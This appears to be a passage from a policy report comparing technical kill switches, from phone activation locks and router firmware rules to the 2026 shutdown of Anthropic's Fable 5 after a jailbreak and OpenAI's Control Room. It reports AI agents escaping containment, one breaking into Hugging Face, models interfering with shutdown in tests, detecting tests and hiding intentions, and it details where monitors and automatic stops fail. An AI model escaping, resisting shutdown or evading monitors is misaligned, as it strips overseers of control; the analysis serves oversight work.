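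The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, wrote to the Home Secretary in October 2025 to ask why the companies had not acted and when the government would hold a second summit with them, as Rowe reported in *MPs ask for answers to mobile phone theft*. Ministers moved slowly. In March 2026 the Home Office accepted in *Mobile Phones* (2026), an answer to a parliamentary question, that cutting stolen phones off from cloud services could reduce their resale value, but it left the police to lead the work with the companies.

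The police made more progress by threatening a law. In June 2026 the force and Apple announced that they would share the identifiers of stolen devices, and that Apple had changed its security worldwide to make stolen phones harder to reuse. Early data showed that a significant number of phones in a recent sample had not been reactivated. The police still wanted minimum technical standards in law, ready for use if the companies fell short. The Science Secretary, Liz Kendall, indicated in a letter that the government was considering such standards in case voluntary measures were not enough (Beyond the Vote, *Correspondence from Secretary of State*, 2026).

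Phone thefts in London fell from 81,439 in 2024 to 71,867 in 2025, and from 49,136 in the first eight months of 2025 to 39,793 in the same months of 2026, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026). Apple's change cannot explain the fall in 2025, because it came later. A worldwide change also would not explain why thefts fell by almost half in Westminster but by only about a fifth across London. The police had concentrated officers in Westminster, so enforcement is the likelier cause there. Criminals have also adapted to better locks. The force reports that they increasingly pose as trusted organisations to get victims' passwords, and sometimes threaten the victims.

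### Weather radar and Wi-Fi

The FCC's problem with routers began with aircraft safety. Some American airports rely on weather radars that detect sudden wind changes near the runway. These radars operate around 5.6 GHz, in a band they share with Wi-Fi. A Wi-Fi device may use that part of the band only if it checks for radar signals and switches channels when it detects one.

In 2009 aviation officials found interference with the weather radar at San Juan, Puerto Rico, and similar cases followed elsewhere. Many involved wireless internet providers' outdoor equipment that had been set up wrongly or had its radar detection turned off. The interference could hide weather from air traffic controllers.

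In most modern routers, software controls the frequency and power of the radio. A manufacturer could therefore get FCC approval for a router that obeyed the limits, and a buyer could then install software that ignored them. Thousands of people were already replacing their routers' firmware, the built-in software that runs the device, with open-source versions such as OpenWrt and DD-WRT. They usually did so to get extra features, or because volunteers often kept fixing security flaws after the manufacturer had stopped.

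The FCC had long been wary of open-source software in this role. In a 2007 decision on software-defined radios, whose software sets how they transmit, it said manufacturers could use open-source code but were not to publish details of their security measures if this would make them easier to defeat. A manufacturer whose security depended entirely on open-source elements would face a high burden in proving that it was adequate. Developers objected that good security measures work even when everybody knows how they work, and that publishing code lets outsiders find its mistakes.

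In 2014 the FCC adopted a rule for devices that use the 5 GHz Wi-Fi bands. Manufacturers had to prevent third parties from reprogramming a device to operate outside the frequencies, power and other radio settings that the FCC had approved. The rule let manufacturers choose how to do this and did not mention routers' other functions.

The guidance that followed in March 2015 went further. It told manufacturers applying for approval to describe how they prevented third-party firmware from being installed on a device, and it gave DD-WRT as an example. A manufacturer could reasonably conclude that the safest answer was to block all such firmware. This was also the cheapest answer, because on many routers the radio code comes in the same package as everything else. Separating them takes engineering work, whereas a router can check a single digital signature on the whole package and refuse anything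 its maker has not signed.

### The developers' counterproposal

Open-source developers, security researchers and amateur radio operators protested that a ban on replacement firmware would leave owners dependent on manufacturers that often stopped supporting their products within a few years. Criminals can use a router with an unpatched flaw to get into a home network or attack other networks. Researchers also used modified routers to develop better Wi-Fi, and community groups used them to build cheap local networks.

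In October 2015 more than 250 people joined the network engineer Dave Täht and Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet's basic protocols, in sending the FCC a counterproposal. They wanted manufacturers to publish the code that controls the radio, let owners control software updates, and fix security flaws and breaches of the radio rules within 45 days of disclosure. Under the proposal, the FCC could withdraw approval from products whose makers failed to comply. This would have regulated the same risk through inspection and repair instead of locking the router. But publishing the code also helps the few people who want to exceed the limits, and a fix does nothing for a router whose owner never installs it.

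The FCC revised its guidance in November 2015. It removed the reference to DD-WRT and explained that it had meant to ban only changes that took the radio outside its approved limits, not open-source firmware. In early 2016 TP-Link, one of the largest router makers, announced that new routers for the American market would no longer accept existing third-party firmware, and blamed the FCC's rules. The rules did not force TP-Link to block everything, since its rival Linksys kept some models open by storing the radio limits separately, where replacement firmware would not overwrite them.

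In August 2016 TP-Link settled an FCC investigation by paying $200,000 and agreeing to work with chip makers and open-source developers on routers that would accept third-party firmware while keeping the radio within its limits. The violation weakened the case for the lock because it came from TP-Link's own software, which had a setting that let users choose another country's rules and transmit above the approved power. A lock against outside firmware would not have removed that setting. The affected frequencies were around 2.4 GHz, far from those used by weather radars.

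### Printers that refuse to make guns

State politicians proposed a similar lock for 3D printers in 2026. Police had been finding more untraceable guns with printed parts, and anybody with a cheap printer can download the designs. In January, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed that printers sold in the state have technology that blocks them from printing guns. Washington's HB 2321, introduced the same month, and California's AB 2047, introduced in February, would also require printers to detect and refuse gun files. In early 2026 all three were still proposals, and no state required such a lock.

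These proposals require more of the device than SB 962 requires of a phone. A phone only has to check whether the right person has signed in. A printer would have to recognise a gun part, usually from a long list of motor movements, because a separate program has already converted the design into those instructions. Colour photocopiers can refuse to copy many banknotes because central banks put a pattern on those notes for that purpose. A gun part carries no such mark, and its designer can change its shape. A detector strict enough to catch modified gun parts would also reject harmless tubes, grips and springs.

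Even a good detector would work only as long as the owner left it in place. Many printers run open-source firmware such as Marlin, which owners may modify and reinstall, and hobbyists build whole printers from ordinary motors and circuit boards. Somebody who wanted to print a gun could install a version without the detector. To prevent this, the manufacturer would have to make the printer reject all unapproved firmware, as TP-Link did with its routers. This would mainly burden hobbyists, schools and small firms that modify their printers for legitimate reasons. California's bill would make it a crime to disable the blocking, but that is unlikely to deter someone already willing to make an illegal gun.

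### What the device needs from its maker

The three locks differ mainly in what a person gives up by cutting the device off from its manufacturer.

| | Phone | Router | 3D printer, as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What enforces the limit | The maker's server, together with the phone | Software on the router | Software on the printer or the computer that prepares the file |
| Effect of replacing or wiping the software | The phone has to ask the server again | The limit may disappear | The detector may disappear |
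| What the device loses without its maker | Activation, and with it most of its value | Official updates | Little, if it prints from a local file |
| Remaining ways around the lock | Stolen passwords, software flaws, sale for parts | Replacement firmware, or a badly designed official setting | Replacement firmware, a home-made printer, an altered design |

A self-contained lock can still be strong if the manufacturer builds it into a chip that accepts only approved software. Most owners will not have the skill to defeat it, and stopping most owners may be enough when the problem is radar interference. The lock is much less useful where one expert can publish a method that everybody else copies. Published AI model weights have the router's weakness because they run without the developer's servers.

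Connecting the lock to a server solves that problem only if the device needs the server. A legislature could order printers to check every file online, but a printer can work without a connection, so its owner could replace the firmware and disconnect it from the internet. An iPhone's buyer, by contrast, wants Apple's services, and the phone's software and hardware make activation hard to skip.

The same dependence gives the manufacturer power over property it has sold. If Apple's servers wrongly reject a phone, its owner cannot fix the problem at home. If a company shut down its servers, a wiped phone might never work again. California's legislators also worried that officials could use the lock to silence people. Under SB 962, a government agency must follow a separate state law on interrupting communications to cut off service this way, and that law generally requires a court order.

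## Two shutdowns of frontier models in 2026

Apple can lock a stolen iPhone only when the phone contacts its servers, but the developer of a hosted AI model runs every copy on machines it owns or rents. In 2026 two American developers had to use that control to shut down models. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two newest models, and within hours the company withdrew both models for all users. On September 20 a research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access. OpenAI's automatic stop failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours after somebody acknowledged an alert.

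### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two products share one underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about another subject, and they urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Fortune (2026) reported. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's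 Fable* (2026).

Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Washington time and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both products down, without explaining the threat. Anthropic did not, and at 5:21 pm it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

The letter required a licence before Anthropic could export or transfer either model to any destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, adds that the requirement applied "until further notice" and that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries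 of concern would obtain the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not tell Anthropic what evidence he had.

### Why everyone lost access

The order did not prohibit Americans in the United States from using Fable 5, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An address or a payment card does not establish citizenship. The order covered a French student in Boston but not her American flatmate, for example, although both might have used the same internet connection. Anthropic could be sure of excluding everyone the order covered only by excluding all users. Rozenshtein called the result a "global kill switch".

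| June 12, Washington time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 pm | Government demands withdrawal by telephone, according to Anthropic's side |
| 5:21 pm | Lutnick's letter arrives |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| About 10 pm | Users have lost access to Fable 5 |

The status notice, preserved in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), came about three and a half hours after the letter. Some of that time presumably went to legal advice and argument, so the technical work may have been quicker. Anthropic had also known since the early afternoon that it might have to act. A developer that learned of an emergency at night, without warning, could easily take longer.

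Anthropic could not cut off all access alone, because other companies resell its models. Amazon's cloud business told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, disabled Fable 5 in its product, and its customers' AI agents switched to Opus 4.8, a less capable Anthropic model. Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026) shows that the incident lasted almost 19 days.

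The order did not cover Anthropic's other models, so many customers could switch to one of those. Switching would have helped little if a customer's product depended on abilities that only Fable 5 had. An order covering all of Anthropic's models would have been much more disruptive.

This was one of the milder ways to stop a model. Anthropic cut off its users but kept the weights, so it could restore service the day after the government gave permission. The order did not require Anthropic to stop running the models, and American staff could presumably have kept using them. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required the ability to stop every copy the developer controlled, and the events of June 12 did not test that ability.

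### Whether access is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. Under export law, the Commerce Department can send one privately to a single company to notify it that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Rozenshtein notes that the department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

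The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The other was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that authorises temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

Either is difficult to apply to Fable 5. Anthropic would probably be exporting technology if it sent the weights abroad, but a user in Canada who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer, not the weights. The department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, and that bill would have been unnecessary if the law already covered remote access.

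The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that foreign laboratories do this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, giving access starts to resemble handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* was not persuaded and called the department's reading "a considerable stretch". Engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code, with difficulty, from its compiled version, yet the rules do not treat giving the compiled version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

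Rozenshtein suggested another argument, that individual answers might count as controlled technology if somebody needed them to build something such as tools for a cyberattack. That would fit the government's stated worry better. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole, including their answers on harmless subjects such as cooking. It also applied to citizens of every country, although the regulation on military intelligence covers specific countries.

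Anthropic objected publicly but complied. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its authority in issuing the order. The government withdrew the order a week later.

The process also attracted criticism. On June 18 four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, and who would decide when access could return (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that no such review had been needed, according to S&P Global (2026). Two of the letter's signatories, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, sponsored the two rival federal AI bills. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would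 put a shutdown power into statute, but its four kinds of covered incident do not include a user's jailbreak.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

The two sides disagreed about how dangerous Amazon's discovery was. Rozenshtein recounts that David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the technique allowed "operability of a cyber weapon". Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports Sacks as saying that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a request to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the administration acted reluctantly.

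Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company had seen it uncover only a few minor, known vulnerabilities. When Anthropic later tested other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the one demonstration of an attack in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask.

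If cheaper models already on sale could do the same things, withdrawing only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did little to keep those abilities from attackers. Anthropic's evidence on this point is more specific than anything the government has made public. Kessler said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", and referred questions about the analysis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body.

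But Anthropic had an obvious interest in the answer, and it chose its own tests. The government's testers, CAISI and the National Security Agency, judged the company's first fixes inadequate and pushed it to do more, a US official told Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). According to Anthropic, CAISI later agreed that both the original and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if the testers thought the safeguards were strong overall but still wanted this particular gap closed.

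### Eighteen days to switch back on

Technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce officials on June 15. On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of approved American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5 again. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first, presumably because the government could name everyone who would have it.

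Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30 in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. By then it had trained an additional classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones. The classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which made Fable 5 slightly less useful to customers. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards for testing.

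The shutdown took an evening, but restoring the models took 18 days, partly because nobody had agreed beforehand what Anthropic would have to fix. The company lost sales of its best product throughout. A developer that expects the same treatment has a reason to consult the government before a release, and Kessler seemed to welcome that. He told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

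An order like this works only if officials can find the company and the company fears the penalty. In this case, the software also followed its instructions. But in September, OpenAI had to stop a model that was already behaving in ways its developers had not intended.

### OpenAI's automatic stop fails

OpenAI had recently rewritten its stopping procedure. After one of its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused some training for two weeks, and on August 18 it announced new automated monitoring. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the monitors were to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff could not confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they had to pause the run immediately.

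The September 20 incident tested that procedure about a month later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives the times from OpenAI's incident report.

| Step | Procedure announced in August | What happened on September 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors alert staff | Within 30 minutes | Within 15 minutes |
| Somebody acknowledges the alert | No separate limit | 3 minutes later |
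| The run stops | Within 30 minutes of the alert, unless it is a false alarm | About two and a half hours after the acknowledgement |

Detection worked well, and a person responded almost at once, but the automatic shutdown did not happen and somebody eventually stopped the run by hand. The alert was genuine, so under the August procedure the run should have ended within half an hour of it, but it took about two and a half hours.

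At Salem in 1983, the automatic stop also failed and people had to step in, but the operators shut the reactor down within 25 seconds. They had a switch in front of them and instruments that showed whether the reactor had shut down. An automatic stop that doesn't clearly show whether it has worked can be worse than none, because whoever sees the alert may assume that the software has dealt with the problem. Like Knight Capital's staff, people at OpenAI had a warning long before the program stopped.

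OpenAI then imposed a much wider stop on itself, suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools, until it had checked its fixes and tried again to break them. It decided not to resume training the model involved and planned to start a new run instead, which meant losing at least some of the computing already done for it.

It was OpenAI's second pause in two months. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the improvements made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. The June order would have been poorly suited to this incident because it restricted who could use a model. The September run had no customers, so someone inside OpenAI had to stop it.

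### Control Room

In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for tracking and stopping the models in its research department. A stop works in three steps, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement:

1. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a problem, it raises an alert or pauses the job, depending on the risk.
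2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as terminated.
3. The next time the job asks for output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses.

An agent needs fresh output from its model for every new step, so refusing that output stops it without its cooperation.

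OpenAI's *Control Room* reports a delay of up to 35 seconds after the decision to intervene. The software that runs the model temporarily stores recent permissions instead of checking with Control Room every time, so a job can continue until its stored permission expires. An agent that takes a step every five seconds could take seven more in that time. OpenAI wants to make the stop instantaneous.

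If the monitors had again taken 15 minutes to detect the problem on September 20, and a working Control Room had then stopped the job automatically, the run would have ended in under 16 minutes instead of nearly three hours. Detection would have taken almost all of that time, so eliminating the 35 seconds needed to stop the job would have made little difference.

#### What happens if Control Room breaks

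Control Room is fail-closed, like Salem's undervoltage attachment. If it breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests that depend on it until the service returns.

This protects against a fault in Control Room. It does not help if the monitoring system misses the problem or sends the wrong identification number, because Control Room would then be working normally and would not refuse the job. September's failure could recur this way. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that, under the safeguards OpenAI published on November 18, a job also stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. That also requires a working connection between the alert and the stop.

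Because Control Room fails closed, a day-long outage would also halt the frontier research that relied on it, and researchers with a deadline would want an exemption. Factory workers bypass machine guards for much the same reason. OpenAI can limit the temptation by making outages rare and recording every exemption.

#### What it covers

By November the system covered all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs that run a model to produce output, and the company was extending it to other research. The covered jobs include evaluations and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. They may not include pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict existing text, because it does not require the model to produce output. This gap would matter less than a gap in coverage of agents, because a model in pretraining is not taking actions.

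OpenAI serves the public through separate systems, which it says are more centralised and already have procedures for taking a model down. The 35-second figure therefore does not measure how quickly the company could stop ChatGPT, whose failure would affect far more people.

Nobody outside OpenAI has published a test of Control Room. An inspector could choose a running job at random, order a stop and time it. This would take little effort, and the result for that job would be hard to fake. Confirming that Control Room's list contains every job would be harder. To check the fail-closed design, somebody would have to switch off Control Room on a working day and see whether research stops.

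### When the machine can react

AI models have sometimes interfered with shutdown in tests, and some appear to detect when they are being tested. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* mentions a Berkeley study in which seven models interfered with shutdown. No earlier regulated device could do either on its own. Volkswagen's cars detected the emissions test because engineers had programmed them to, and investigators could eventually find the code. An AI model may behave this way without its developers intending it, and they may not know where to look for the cause.

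A successful drill is therefore weaker evidence for an AI model than for a circuit breaker. A breaker that opens in a test may stick later because of dirt or wear, but its behavior doesn't depend on whether it is being tested. A model's behavior might, so if it accepts shutdown during an obvious exercise, its developer still has to ask whether it would do so in the middle of a task it treated as real.

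Control Room reduces this problem at the moment of stopping, because the refusal happens in software outside the model. The model's reaction matters only if the model can alter that software or run somewhere else. Detection is more vulnerable, because the monitors rely partly on the reasoning that a model writes down as it works. Fortune reported in August that research by Anthropic and others had found that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's actual goals. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI said the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

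## Open-weight models: what a shutdown duty can reach

Anthropic and OpenAI could stop their models in 2026 because they controlled the weights. Once a developer publishes the weights, a shutdown order to the developer stops only the developer's own copies. Stopping the others depends on cloud companies, websites, chip owners and foreign governments. California's legislature accepted this in 2024 and limited its shutdown duty to the copies a developer controls. The bill now before Congress covers companies that earn a lot of money by serving a model, so a company that only publishes one would probably fall outside it.

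### A published model and a shutdown order

Suppose an American company publishes a model as large as Kimi K3, which needs about sixteen high-end chips to run. Within two months 10,000 people download it, though most lack the chips to run it. Six cloud companies offer it as a hosted service. Another 200 organisations run it on machines they own or rent, and users upload 300 modified versions. Then investigators find that the model can help an amateur attack a water system, and the government orders the developer to shut it down.

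The developer can stop its own service within hours, as Anthropic did, and take down its download page. But the 10,000 copies already downloaded keep working, and the developer may not know who has them.

The website that distributes the files can delete them. It can easily find exact copies by computing a short fingerprint of each file and searching for matches. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so the 300 modified versions would not match. To find those, the site would have to rely on uploaders having named the original model, or compare the weights directly. Anyone who already has the files can share them elsewhere. In March 2023, somebody used a file-sharing network to leak LLaMA, a model that Meta had given only to approved researchers. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies kept circulating.

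The six cloud companies can stop their services quickly if someone sends them the order too. If they handle 95% of all requests, most use of the model ends that day. The remaining 5% would probably include the people who most want to misuse it, so risk would fall by less than use.

| Where the copies are | Who can stop them | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer | The same ones as for any hosted model |
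| Download sites | Each site | Modified versions and copies on other sites |
| Cloud companies' hosted services | Each company | The order has to cover them |
| Machines that customers rent | The customer or the cloud operator | The operator may not know what is running |
| Privately owned machines | The owner | Officials have to find them |
| Other countries | The owner or the local government | The order may have no force there |

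### How California's bill came to exempt released copies

SB 1047 went through several drafts before it had a shutdown duty that a developer of open models could meet. The first draft, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered all copies and derivatives on computers in the "custody, control, or possession of a person", and defined a person as almost any individual or organisation. Read literally, this required a developer to be able to stop copies on strangers' computers, unless it could first show that the model had no hazardous capability.

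| Version | What a full shutdown had to stop |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | Every copy and derivative held by "a person" |
| June 5 | Copies held by the original developer or a cluster operator, with an exception for models released under standard, non-negotiated licences |
| June 20 | Training, "a covered model", and derivatives the developer controls |
| Final, August | Training, and covered models and derivatives the developer controls |

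The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the June 5 exception was hard to interpret and did not go far enough. It argued that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be held responsible for uses they could not control. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) responded by rewriting the definition to let developers put the capability in the hardware that trains or runs a model. In its analysis, the committee assured open-source developers that the models they download would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

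The committee also closed a loophole that favoured developers. The bill had exempted derivatives from most of its requirements and counted an unmodified copy as a derivative. A company could therefore have trained a model, copied it onto different machines and claimed the copy was exempt.

The new wording was still ambiguous. It limited derivatives to those the developer controls, but it put no such limit on "a covered model", which could be read to include one the developer had already published. In August the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in Fortune (2024) that the kill switch would "shackle open-source development", because programmers would hesitate to build on a program that somebody might delete. The AI researcher Gary Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the duty did not apply to open models once they had left the developer's control. Brookings' *Misrepresentations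 of California's AI safety bill* (2024) accused the bill's opponents of several clear distortions but found the claim about open models harder to judge because of the ambiguity.

The final amendments settled the matter by applying the phrase "controlled by a developer" to covered models as well. Yoshua Bengio (2024), an AI researcher who supported the bill, explained that this limit was meant to let open-source developers comply. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was more critical in *Guide to SB 1047*, describing the limit as a special exemption for open models and noting that they can be unsafe partly because not every copy can be shut down.

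Mowshowitz has a point about incentives. A company that published its weights and ran no service of its own would have had nothing to shut down after training, so the shutdown duty would have been lightest for the kind of release that is hardest to control.

### What SB 1047 still asked of open releases

The bill compensated for this by regulating the decision to publish. Under the final text from the California Legislature, a developer had to plan its safety tests before training began, and the plan had to address the risk that others would later modify the model. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and then take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, it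 could not release the model.

A court would have had to decide what "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in American negligence law, meant for a model that anybody can retrain. Brookings noted that a committed person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A developer that knew this could hardly rely on the model refusing dangerous requests. It would have had to show that the model was safe enough even after somebody had removed that safeguard.

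Critics of SB 1047 objected to making developers responsible for other people's changes to their models. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quotes Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation, who warned of "indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training". But under the bill, anyone who spent over $10 million on further training counted as a developer and became responsible for the result. The original developer remained responsible for changes that cost less.

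That cut-off was far above what it takes to change a model's behaviour. The Assembly committee cited OpenAI's guidance that fine-tuning starts to have an effect after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). According to a leaked estimate, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety against all fine-tuning below the cut-off. The final bill eased this difficulty by requiring reasonable care instead of a guarantee, and by excluding harms that the developer's own conduct did not cause or materially enable.

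The decision to publish a model's weights is the developer's last chance to prevent harm from the published model. A developer could postpone that decision by offering the model only as a hosted service for its first six months. If a serious problem emerged in that time, the developer could still withdraw the model completely.

### The federal bill covers serving, not publishing

H.R. 9917, the bill before the US House of Representatives, covers only companies that serve a model and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A company that uploads a model's weights and earns nothing from running them would therefore fall outside the bill. A cloud company that served somebody else's published model could be covered, which makes sense because it can turn off its copies.

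The revenue test works badly when many companies serve the same model. If each of the six cloud companies in the example earned $200 million a year from it, their combined revenue would be $1.2 billion, yet the bill would cover none of them. The bill would cover a hosted model with the same total revenue, because one company would earn all of it.

It is unclear how the bill treats a company that both publishes and serves a model. The bill requires the capability to stop inference of a covered technology "of such covered entity" but has no equivalent of California's "controlled by a developer". The Secretary of Homeland Security could reasonably read "of such covered entity" to mean the company's own service. If the Secretary included downloaded copies, no company could comply, and the rule would in effect ban covered companies from publishing weights.

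The Secretary updates the definitions each year and must consider how weights are made available. An update could exempt open models or cover more of the companies that host them. Congress could avoid leaving such a large question to one department by copying California's four words.

### Websites, cloud companies and data centres

A duty on model-sharing sites would cost little and would probably slow the spread of a dangerous model. A law could require a site to remove a model promptly on a valid order, along with any derivatives it can identify, and to notify people who had downloaded it. The notice would help careful users, such as a hospital that would stop using the model if it knew of the danger. But the site can't make anyone delete a copy, and thousands of people may download a popular model on its first day.

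Cloud companies have more power because they can stop a model that is already running. They know which models they sell as a service, but they know much less about what runs on the machines they rent to customers, who install their own software and may encrypt their work. To comply with an order to shut down one model, a cloud company might have to ask customers what they run, look for suspicious patterns of chip use, or inspect machines that hold confidential data.

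SB 1047 gave this job to operators of large clusters. The June 2024 version of the bill required them to be able to shut down machines that a customer was using to train a covered model. By July, according to Orrick's *California Looks to Regulate Cutting-Edge Frontier AI Models* (2024), the duty also included machines used to operate customers' models. The legislature was thus giving cloud operators more responsibility for other people's copies while clarifying that developers did not have to stop them.

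Even so, the duty would have missed most copies of a published model. It applied only when a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, which meant more than 10^26 operations. Suppose a customer rents sixteen chips to run a downloaded model, and each chip performs 10^16 operations per second, a generous figure. Running at full speed, the chips would take about 20 years to reach 10^26 operations. A law meant to stop published models would need to apply to any customer running a named model, whatever the customer's size.

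Britain's NC12 comes closer to this. The minister's order would go to the data centre, so it would not matter who had developed the model or whether its weights were public. The operator would need a way to find the model among its customers' workloads, or it might have to shut down the whole building. The order would also have to meet NC12's emergency conditions, including a compromised network, so the clause would not help in the water-system example until after an attack.

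### Chips that need permission to run

The chip licences that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) proposed in 2024 would in principle reach machines that no cloud company controls. According to Axios, versions of the technology exist, but CNAS thought they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to coordinate to put the mechanism in all such chips.

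A chip licence is poorly suited to stopping one model because it applies to the whole chip, which may also run harmless programs such as weather forecasts. Officials would have to find out which chips were running the dangerous model, and cutting those off would stop everything else on them. The licence would be more useful for enforcing other duties. For example, a government could refuse to renew the licences of a data centre that ignored shutdown orders. Neither use would affect chips that companies have already bought without the mechanism.

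Congress has moved towards tracking chips instead of disabling them. In 2025 Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who used to design chips, wanted rules to verify where exported chips were and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which he cosponsors, kept only the tracking. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft avoided mandatory kill switches and left more invasive measures, such as slowing a chip down, to a feasibility study.

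The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Secretary a year from enactment to require that chips exported to or transferred within foreign countries have a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The mechanism could be software, hardware or "periodic" inspections. Rehman objects that the bill doesn't require surprise inspections, and that advance notice would give a smuggler time to move chips back before the inspector arrives. Emissions regulators had a similar problem with tests that manufacturers could predict.

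Another option is to time how long the chip takes to reply to a challenge from a server in a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the challenge must have come from within 1,000 km of the server. A chip that is supposed to be in Singapore but is in Beijing, about 4,500 km away, would need more than 40 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore.

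This check would show where a chip is but not what it is running. A chip in an approved data centre in Frankfurt would pass while running any published model. The act also does not cover chips that stay in the United States. The check could still give governments a better list of where large numbers of chips are, which they would need for any later duty on the chips' owners.

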